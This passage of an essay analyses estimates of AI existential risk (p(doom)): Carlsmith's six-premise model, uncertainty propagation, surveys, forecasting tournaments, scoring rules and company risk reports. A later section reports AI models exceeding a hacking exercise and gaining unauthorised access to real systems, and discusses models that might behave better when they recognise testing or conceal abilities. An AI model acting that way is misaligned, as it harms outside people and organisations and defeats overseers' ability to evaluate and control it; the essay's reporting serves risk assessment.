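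The difference in degree is very large, however. Feynman could consult the records of thousands of rockets and 250,000 seconds of engine tests. The arguments about the atmosphere and the colliders used theories that physicists had tested for decades, and collisions similar to those in the colliders had already occurred naturally on the Moon and the stars. No comparable theory predicts what a superintelligent AI would do, and no one has observed a civilization that built one and survived. Existing AI systems provide some evidence, but it is more like the evidence from the shuttle's early flights than the evidence from the Moon. Their record can reveal faults, as the early flights revealed eroded O-rings, but the absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence that much more powerful systems would be safe.

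The collider physicists did not need to estimate a probability of catastrophe, because they had an argument that the danger did not exist, which critics could check for flaws. AI researchers have no such argument for superintelligence, so they can't settle the question in the same way.

The formula for flawed arguments still applies to their estimates, both high and low. Suppose someone's argument puts the risk at 0.01%, the upper end of Yann LeCun's estimate, but they accept a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% risk of doom if it is. Their overall p(doom) should be 0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 1%. If the argument instead gives Roman Yampolskiy's 99.999999%, with the same 20% chance of a flaw and a 50% risk of doom if there is one, the overall figure should be about 90%. To defend either original figure, a person would have to be almost certain of an argument that nobody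 has been able to test as physicists tested theirs.

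## Whether a step-by-step model can supply the missing calculation

Experimentalists complain that people who publish a p(doom) don't show how they calculated it. One answer is to split the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the estimates. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He estimated a probability of about 5% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

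He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so the term covers some outcomes that people survive. He considers only one route to it, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

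| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Carlsmith's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | His own forecast, informed by his colleagues' research |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Many tasks seem to need planning, but collections of specialised systems might do them instead |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Developers don't directly control what a trained system aims at, but training and testing may remove most of the danger |
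| 4. Some APS systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Careless organisations will use them, but earlier accidents may prompt people to act |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | $1 trillion is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, but a world with that much damage is already in trouble |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | He had not thought about this one very much |

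The calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

Each credence is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true. The 65% for premise 4, for example, is the probability of trillion-dollar damage in a world where APS systems exist, people want them and safe ones are much harder to build. Multiplying the credences is therefore valid even if the steps aren't independent, and any error in the answer comes from the six inputs or from routes to catastrophe that the steps leave out.

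In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He didn't say in the note announcing this which premises had changed, but raising the two 40% figures to 56% would be enough. Treating the first two premises as settled, which seems more reasonable now that companies are competing to build AI agents, would raise the estimate nearly as far, because the other four multiply to 9.9%. The model is useful for this kind of revision because a person can replace one input when evidence about it arrives and see how the total changes.

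### How errors in the steps combine

A physicist would next check how much the answer changes if the inputs are wrong. Raising the probability of every premise by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. The higher result is about eight times the lower, and few people would claim to know any of the premises to within ten points.

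The range is narrower if the errors are independent, because some will be too high and others too low. The rule the student used for the pendulum then applies, with a term for each premise:

(uncertainty of result / result)² = (0.10/0.65)² + (0.10/0.80)² + ... + (0.10/0.95)²

The right-hand side is about 0.20, so the uncertainty is about 45% of the result, which gives 5.1% ± 2.3%. The two premises at 40% contribute more than 60% of the sum because ten points is a quarter of each one's value.

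But one person chose all six numbers, and someone who is too gloomy about AI in general will probably be too gloomy at several steps. Carlsmith admits that his friends and colleagues are "heavily selected" for worrying about the subject, and that this probably affects his judgement in ways he can't fully correct. This is a systematic error, so the wider range is safer.

Even a ten-point margin of error on each premise is a guess. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values for the six premises, the result ran from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Six premises at 46% each give about 1%, and six at 86% each give about 40%. A person could assign either probability to the individual premises without seeming extreme.

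### A simulation and a dispute about averages

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, argued in 2022 that the spread of possible answers matters at least as much as the central estimate. His argument was an entry in a competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if people built human-level AI, and Bates's headline figure was 1.6%.

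He surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert, and asked them for the probability of each step in a model based on Carlsmith's, without the 2070 deadline. He then simulated many possible worlds by drawing a value for each step from the range of answers and multiplying the values. In more than half of these worlds, the risk of an out-of-control AI causing a catastrophe was below 3%.

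Bates took the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had applied it to the Drake equation. The equation estimates the number of civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying factors such as the rate at which stars form and the share of planets on which life begins. In one of their illustrations, nine factors each have a best estimate of 1 in 10, and the galaxy has 100 billion stars. Multiplying these gives 100 civilisations, which makes an empty galaxy seem almost impossible. But if each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, the galaxy is empty in about a fifth of simulations. The average is still 100, because a few simulations produce very large numbers.

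The method works well for the Drake equation because an average number of civilisations doesn't show whether any exist. Carlsmith's model, by contrast, already outputs the probability of the event people want to know about, so the average of that probability is the answer, provided it is the right kind of average.

A smaller example shows why people disagreed about Bates's figure. Imagine a catastrophe that needs two things to go wrong, each with a chance that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The overall risk is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with equal probability. The ordinary average of these four risks is 25%, and the median is 9%. The geometric mean of odds gives 12.5%. It is found by turning each risk into odds, multiplying the four odds together, taking the fourth root and converting the result back to a probability. Bates's 1.6% was this last kind of average.

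Forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds to combine several people's opinions about one event, but it is the wrong average for someone who doesn't know which of several worlds is the real one. If there were 400 worlds, 100 of each of the four kinds, the catastrophe would happen in 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 of them, so the right credence is 25%. Multiplying the two average inputs, 50% and 50%, gives the same answer without a simulation. Bates's respondents had mostly given overall risks slightly above the Future Fund's 15%, and the simulation gave no reason to think they should have said 1.6%.

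Drawing each step's probability separately also mixes pessimists' answers with optimists'. If the two probabilities in the example are instead either both 90% or both 10%, the risk is either 81% or 1%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%.

Bates was right that an average can hide how much it might change with further research. His survey also showed that the experts and the other respondents gave similar answers to most questions, and that almost all the difference between their totals came from one step, the chance that people could stop an AI that misbehaved. The experts put that chance at about one in four, and the others put it at about even.

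### Long chains and missing routes

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks models of this kind make almost any outcome look unlikely, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

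The fallacy arises partly because people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start. Likewise, by the time Carlsmith's fifth premise applies, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite strong incentives to prevent it, which is evidence that people are bad at controlling them. If a reader took this fully into account and gave premise 4 a credence of 80% and premise 5 a credence of 60%, the combined probability would be 9.5%.

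The other cause is a reluctance to give very high probabilities. A person who never gives a step more than 90% can't reach an overall probability above 53% with six steps, or above 28% with twelve. The answer then depends on how many steps the person divides the argument into.

Carlsmith discusses both problems. As a partial check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because he had already spent a long time with the six-premise version and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. He also points out a danger in using fewer steps, which is that someone who estimates the conclusion directly may not notice how many things have to happen first. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a reason to distrust a low probability from a long chain of premises, but it doesn't provide a way to work out the right one.

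A chain also leaves out every catastrophe that doesn't follow its steps. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. A system that lacks one of the three APS properties might seek power too. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, though he calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled". He doesn't count disasters in which people use obedient AI systems to seize power, or in which AI causes a catastrophe without seeking power. If the six inputs are right, his 5% is therefore a lower bound on the risk from all routes.

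He also has a doubt that would move his estimate in the opposite direction. The whole story feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such stories usually turn out to be wrong for reasons nobody discussed. He tried to allow for this in his numbers, but no rule determines how large the allowance should be, either for this doubt or for the missing routes.

### An estimate that rose fivefold in a year

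Liam Robins, a blogger in Washington, has published enough of his working to show what can change the result of a model like this. He started from a list of eleven claims by Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate programme about AI doom. Shapira argues that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of the claims, for example that human-level AI isn't coming soon or that a misaligned AI would spare us. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) assigned probabilities to most of the claims and combined them in a flowchart, which gave a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040. He calls this kind of result his "inside view".

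He then multiplied 30.63% by three discounts: 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because highly successful forecasters thought the risk was tiny, and 0.6 because AI developers and governments didn't seem alarmed. Together these come to 0.09, which gives 2.76%.

In August 2026 Robins's estimate was more than five times as high. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gives the earlier figure as 3.38%, from an inside view of 37.5%. The discounts must have been the same, since 37.5% × 0.09 is 3.38%, so the two versions of the earlier estimate differ in the flowchart. The discrepancy probably comes from one input, the chance that AI won't try to conquer the universe. Robins put it at 50% in the 2025 post, but in the 2026 post he puts it at 25% and describes this as unchanged.

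The old method also misapplied Bayes' theorem. Robins called his discounts Bayes factors but multiplied the probability by them, when he should have multiplied the odds. An inside-view probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6, and 0.6 × 0.09 gives odds of 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%.

New evidence about the claims accounts for little of the rise in Robins's p(doom) to 17.42%. He became more confident that human-level AI will arrive soon and less confident that intelligence brings moral goodness. He also became slightly more hopeful that people could stop a dangerous system, because recent accidents had caught the attention of companies and officials. Together, these changes raised his inside view to 42.22%. With the old discounts, his p(doom) would have gone from 3.38% to 3.80%.

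Almost all the rest came from a new way of allowing for other people's opinions. He dropped the first and third discounts. His reasons for dropping the third included some new facts, such as a statement in July 2026 by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies who wanted the government to help slow the pace of development. He kept the forecasters, whose median was 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, but gave them a weight of 60% in an ordinary average:

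0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Robins says the 60% weight is "largely arbitrary" and that he could have averaged in another way. A weight of 80% would have given 9.1%, and 40% would have given 25.7%. Keeping the 60% but using the geometric mean of odds, as Bates did, would have given 4.9%. A reader who sees only "17.42%" might think the last two digits are meaningful, but the choice of average alone can change the first digit.

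A commenter on the 2025 post noticed that the discounts mattered more than the eleven claims. The discounts combined to a factor of 0.09, so even an inside view of 100% would have become 9%. The commenter also suspected that Robins might have chosen different discounts if he had reached a different inside view. Robins acknowledged that he expected an answer between 1% and 5% before he started, and that readers should be suspicious when a calculation confirms what its author already believed. He has been unusually open about this, and a person who states a p(doom) without a calculation may be making the same adjustments without writing them down.

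### Company risk reports

In 2025, Max Tegmark proposed that each AI company calculate its own "Compton constant", the chance that it will lose control of a highly advanced AI. Companies would have to state their assumptions, which others could then criticise. But the physicists who studied the atmosphere had equations for how hot air gains and loses energy. A company that lacked an equivalent for AI would have to fill in the steps by judgement, as Carlsmith did. Several companies could also agree on a figure because they shared the same mistaken assumption.

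Anthropic's published risk reports are more modest, presenting evidence about existing models and concluding with a level of risk in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Evan Hubinger was one of the two internal reviewers. His estimate of "more than 10%" is consistent with that verdict because it concerns systems that nobody had yet built.

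By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The two phrases have no agreed values, so people outside the company can't tell whether the assessed risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

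Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a chain of claims, like Carlsmith's, but rates their likelihood in words instead of percentages. It claims that models are "unlikely" to have strong abilities that they conceal, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support the second claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to go wrong, an examination of how the company trained these models, and tests of the models themselves. Anthropic thinks that each line makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it very unlikely.

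Whether these pieces of evidence add up in this way depends on how far they could fail together, as with the four safeguards in the earlier example. If models recognise when people are testing them and behave better, that could undermine several pieces at once. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, and it would affect at least the tests of current models and the experience with earlier ones.

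METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had raised the same concern in March. Its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on an earlier model was over how well tests could detect misalignment in models that had information about the tests (METR, 2026). In a separate *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR thought that a survey of Anthropic's own staff, which was part of the evidence, revealed little about the overall risk.

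Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August report on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because they judged that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

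That last criticism is the most serious to an experimentalist, because a verdict that would be "low" either way is not evidence of a low risk. METR's own reason for agreeing avoids this problem, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims. But this reason will weaken as models improve.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. They also saw examples that weren't in the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

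METR had much greater access for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records the company's explanation that the information could help its competitors. This may be a good reason, but Adrian Kent could find the errors in the collider reports only because the physicists had published their reasoning.

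### Which steps anyone has measured

Some inputs to these arguments do come from measurement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise: retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left the model's internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the exercise allowed and affected real people and organisations. That is a rate of 21%, with a statistical uncertainty of about 6 percentage points.

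A second measurement came from Anthropic's search of its own records. The company found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an automated scan of roughly 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million.

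These two rates differ by a factor of about 25 million, mainly because the first comes from a single exercise that invited hacking, while most of the transcripts in the second probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. The second rate also depends on how good the search was. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four incidents because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Neither rate estimates how often a much more capable system would seek power, and no tested formula connects them to such an estimate.

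Some tests of what AI systems can do bear on Carlsmith's first premise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July 2026, though the risk of catastrophe was still low. The second premise concerns incentives, which investment and sales partly reveal. For the third and fourth, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates out claims that researchers can investigate in existing systems, such as whether the systems develop misaligned goals, seek power, or know when they are in training. The incidents are relevant to these claims, but the fourth premise also requires over a trillion dollars of damage.

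The sixth premise is a judgement about what makes the future valuable, so no experiment could settle it. The fifth is a factual claim, but nobody has observed a world in which AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, so no one has measured how often people would regain control. Changing Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise to 4% would lower his total from 5% to 0.5%, and changing it to 80% would raise the total to 10%.

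## Whether forecasts of AI doom are repeatable and can be checked

Without a tested model, a p(doom) is only as good as the judgement of the person who gives it. Researchers can test that judgement much as a physicist would test an unfamiliar instrument, without knowing how it works inside. Measuring the same thing several times shows whether the readings are repeatable, and measuring things with known values shows whether they are accurate. Readings can be repeatable without being accurate, as with a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees.

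### Five months of argument

The most thorough test of repeatability came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. Participants made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute offered money both for accuracy and for persuading others.

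The AI experts and the superforecasters finished far apart. Their median probabilities of human extinction by AI were:

| Deadline | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | about 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | about 8 |

Members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

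The tournament's own report, quoted in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, found that "few minds were changed" after months of discussion, even among the most active participants. This suggests that people didn't disagree only because some of them hadn't heard the best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again, asking 22 selected superforecasters and AI specialists to look for the sources of their disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* reported in 2024 that the worried and sceptical groups still had medians of roughly 20% and 0.1% at the end. Many of their disagreements came from general views about how the world works and had little to do with AI.

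The gap suggests that at least one group shares a systematic error. A larger sample would not reduce that error, so more participants would probably not have closed the gap.

The result also depends on how the group was selected. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting about existential risks gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38% was for extinction alone, but most of the difference probably comes from who attends such a meeting.

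### How the wording changes the answer

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published in leading venues. According to the group's summary, which DailyAI reproduced, the median probability that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similar was at least 5% in all four versions of the question, and between a third and a half of respondents gave more than 10%.

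That is fairly good agreement, but the versions weren't equivalent. In one, respondents gave the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. In another, they gave the probability that people would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would cause the same outcome. The median was 10%, although the second event is a special case of the first and can't be more probable. AI Impacts gave the two versions to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps the mention of losing control made a disaster easier to imagine. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change.

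A much larger discrepancy appeared in the same survey's questions about when AI would match people. The researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it was 69 years later. Anyone who uses such a date to estimate P(S), the chance that someone builds superintelligence by a deadline, could get a very different p(doom) by choosing the other question.

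AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that answers are sensitive to framing, but the survey asks almost the same questions each time, so one year can be compared with another. The median for extinction was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, while the date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The 5% is therefore repeatable in one sense, though what it measures is less clear. A researcher who thinks the chance is small but not negligible may write 5% without having calculated anything. The survey's paper, in a passage that Shendruk quotes, warns of signs that "these experts are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask".

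The format of the answer can matter even more than the wording of the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with American graduates, switching from percentages to "1 in X", with examples of rare events, lowered the median by a factor of about 600,000. By comparison, the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight. The format probably had this effect because people who write percentages tend to treat 1% as the smallest ordinary answer, whereas people who write "1 in X" think of lottery tickets and lightning. Nobody knows how far experts would move in the same experiment, though it would be cheap to run.

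A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question that didn't mention extinction, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, concludes that on the whole they are not. This is consistent with the 5% figure, because a person can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance, which are already happening. But someone who knew only one of the two surveys would have a misleading picture of the field.

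*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This policy view can't be converted into a probability, because someone with a p(doom) of 1% might want to slow down, and someone with 20% might want their own country to go faster for fear of a rival.

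In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in each round and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. This method shows what a group thinks after discussion, but the final answers are not 272 independent readings, because each expert has seen what the others said. The threshold for a catastrophe was also low by the standards of this debate, since a financial loss of $100 billion, less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, was enough.

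### How to grade a forecast

Repeatability would matter less if researchers could tell which forecasters are accurate. The usual method is to wait for the outcomes and then score the forecasts. Part of this is checking calibration, or whether events that a forecaster calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still make forecasts that are almost useless. Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. One forecaster says 50% every day. Another says 90% on 50 of the days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 50, 5 of which are wet. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The second also has a better average Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.25, where lower is better.

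The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for someone who was certain and right, and more negative for someone who was further out. The two scores treat rare events very differently:

| Forecast | Brier, event doesn't happen | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event doesn't happen | Logarithmic, event happens |
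|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 | −13.8 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

If the event happens, forecasts of 1% and 1 in a million get nearly the same Brier score, but the logarithmic score penalizes the second much more heavily. If the event doesn't happen, the two forecasts score nearly the same under either rule.

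Neither score can be calculated for a forecast about 2100 until 2100. The XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring instead, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The idea is that if everyone tries to work out the truth, the truth is the best guide to everyone else's answer. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for AI, because forecasters have little evidence to bring them closer to the truth. They also point out that the XPT's medians are now published. A forecaster who wants to match the others in a future tournament can start from 3% or 0.38% and adjust slightly, so later agreement might only mean that everyone had read the same report.

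### Forecasters' records on politics and on AI

Most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the XPT's organisers. Between 1984 and 2003 he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. The average expert did only slightly better than chance, and simple statistical rules did better than the experts. In a tournament that an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011, Tetlock's team identified the superforecasters, who were much more accurate and stayed accurate from year to year.

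Harford (2026), an economist and journalist, writes in *The problem with P(doom)* that Tetlock's method was to tie each forecast to something objective, then "set a deadline and wait". He notes that this is not wholly satisfactory when the forecast is that everyone will die. The long deadlines are also a problem. Most questions in the tournament had answers within about a year, and Tetlock had earlier found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. XPT participants forecast events 78 years away.

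Some of the XPT's questions had much shorter deadlines, and in September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of how accurate those forecasts had been. One question was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which it did in July 2025. According to the institute, superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Both groups had thought this unlikely, but the result favours the experts by a ratio of about 3.7 to 1 because they gave it the higher probability.

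Later forecasts of AI progress show the same pattern. Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it, slightly. Someone who assumed that events these executives promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted well.

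| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
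| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

These five errors are all in the same direction, but they aren't independent. Todd attributes his own mainly to one mistake. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. A physicist would call this a systematic error. Todd also compared the numbers informally instead of calculating a score, and he has a reputation to defend as someone who expects rapid progress, though he reports his own misses as freely as other people's.

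The record weakens one argument for the XPT's lower figure. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that if people trust any of these estimates, it should be the superforecasters', because trained generalists usually forecast better than specialists. But the specialists have since predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters.

The experts' 3% estimate for extinction may still be wrong. Suppose a superforecaster's 0.38% came from a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2100 and a 0.95% risk of extinction if it arrives. If recent progress made them certain that it would arrive, their estimate would rise to 0.95%, which is still less than a third of the experts' median. To reach 3%, they would also have to raise their estimate of how dangerous superintelligence is, and olympiad results aren't direct evidence about that danger.

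Forecasters have predicted AI's effects more accurately than its abilities. Todd and most others expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Extinction would be an effect of AI, so this record is arguably more relevant to it than forecasts of test scores are. But the record covers a period in which AI was too weak to cause extinction.

Questions about AI progress also need careful definitions. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, about whether machines would reach "intelligence parity" with people before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together gave it a 96% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity by performance in university exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A forecaster who gets this right has shown some skill at predicting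 exam results, but outcomes that are easier to check are often further from what people want to know.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Even a long record might not reveal that a forecaster overestimates rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who are asked about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but by Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that F has the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that the tendency to overestimate rare risks is "empirically undetectable".

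The totals are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions. Most of the difference in their scores comes from luck, since one will happen to get more surprising outcomes. In a real tournament, everyone answers the same questions. Whenever the true probability is above 1%, F and G give identical forecasts and get identical scores, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the difference between them.

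Suppose they both answer a question whose true probability is 0.1%. F says 0.1% and G says 1%. If the event doesn't happen, F's logarithmic score is better by ln(0.999 / 0.99), or 0.009. If it does happen, F's score is worse by ln(0.01 / 0.001), or 2.3. On average F gains:

0.999 × 0.009 − 0.001 × 2.3 ≈ 0.007

Averaging over all true probabilities from 0 to 1% gives F a gain of about 0.0025 per question. The variance of the gain also happens to be about 0.0025. After n questions, F's expected lead is 0.0025 × n, with a standard deviation of √(0.0025 × n). For a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations, so:

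n = 1.645² × 0.0025 / 0.0025² ≈ 1,080

About a thousand questions are enough to distinguish F from G if all the true probabilities are below 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one question in a hundred helps distinguish F from G, so about 108,000 questions are needed.

The same method gives roughly the order of magnitude that Narayanan and Kapoor found for the case they describe, in which F and G are given separate questions. The average gain over the full range of probabilities is 0.000025 per question, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance at 0.1, so n is 1.645² × 0.1 / 0.000025², or about 400 million. With the Brier score, giving F and G the same questions reduces the number of questions needed even more, from over a trillion to about 80,000.

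These calculations assume that F's lead is normally distributed, which slightly overstates F's chance of being ahead. Only about five of the 1,080 events would happen, and F would receive a heavy penalty for each. With this corrected, F has about a 93% chance of being ahead after 1,080 questions. A 95% chance requires about 1,400 questions, or 140,000 over the full range.

This fault can therefore be detected. Someone who answered three suitable questions a day would have answered 1,080 within a year, and an AI system could do it much faster. The error is even easier to detect when a person says 1% and the true probability is 1 in a million. By the 3/n rule for events that have never happened, about 300 independent questions would be enough. If the person said 1 in 10,000 instead, it would take about 30,000.

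But the organisers would need hundreds of questions about independent events that they had good reason to think were extremely unlikely. Three hundred questions about ways one war might start would not count as 300 independent questions. Ordinary tournaments have few such questions, because nearly all would resolve as "no" and forecasters would find them dull.

Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument, which the Cosmos Institute essay also makes, is that skill at forecasting ordinary questions may not carry over to extinction. A forecaster who passed the test above would have shown that they don't overestimate the probability of rare events in general, but they might still overestimate or underestimate the probability of extinction.

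Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity and can never recover, so they think an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of their range. They correct this in a footnote, since a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the mean of the range. For someone who is equally unsure whether a risk is 10% or 1 in a million, the mean is 5%. That is the right credence for a person in that position, as 25% was in the example with 400 possible worlds, even though it looks alarmist beside the lower figure.

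### Forecasts of smaller disasters

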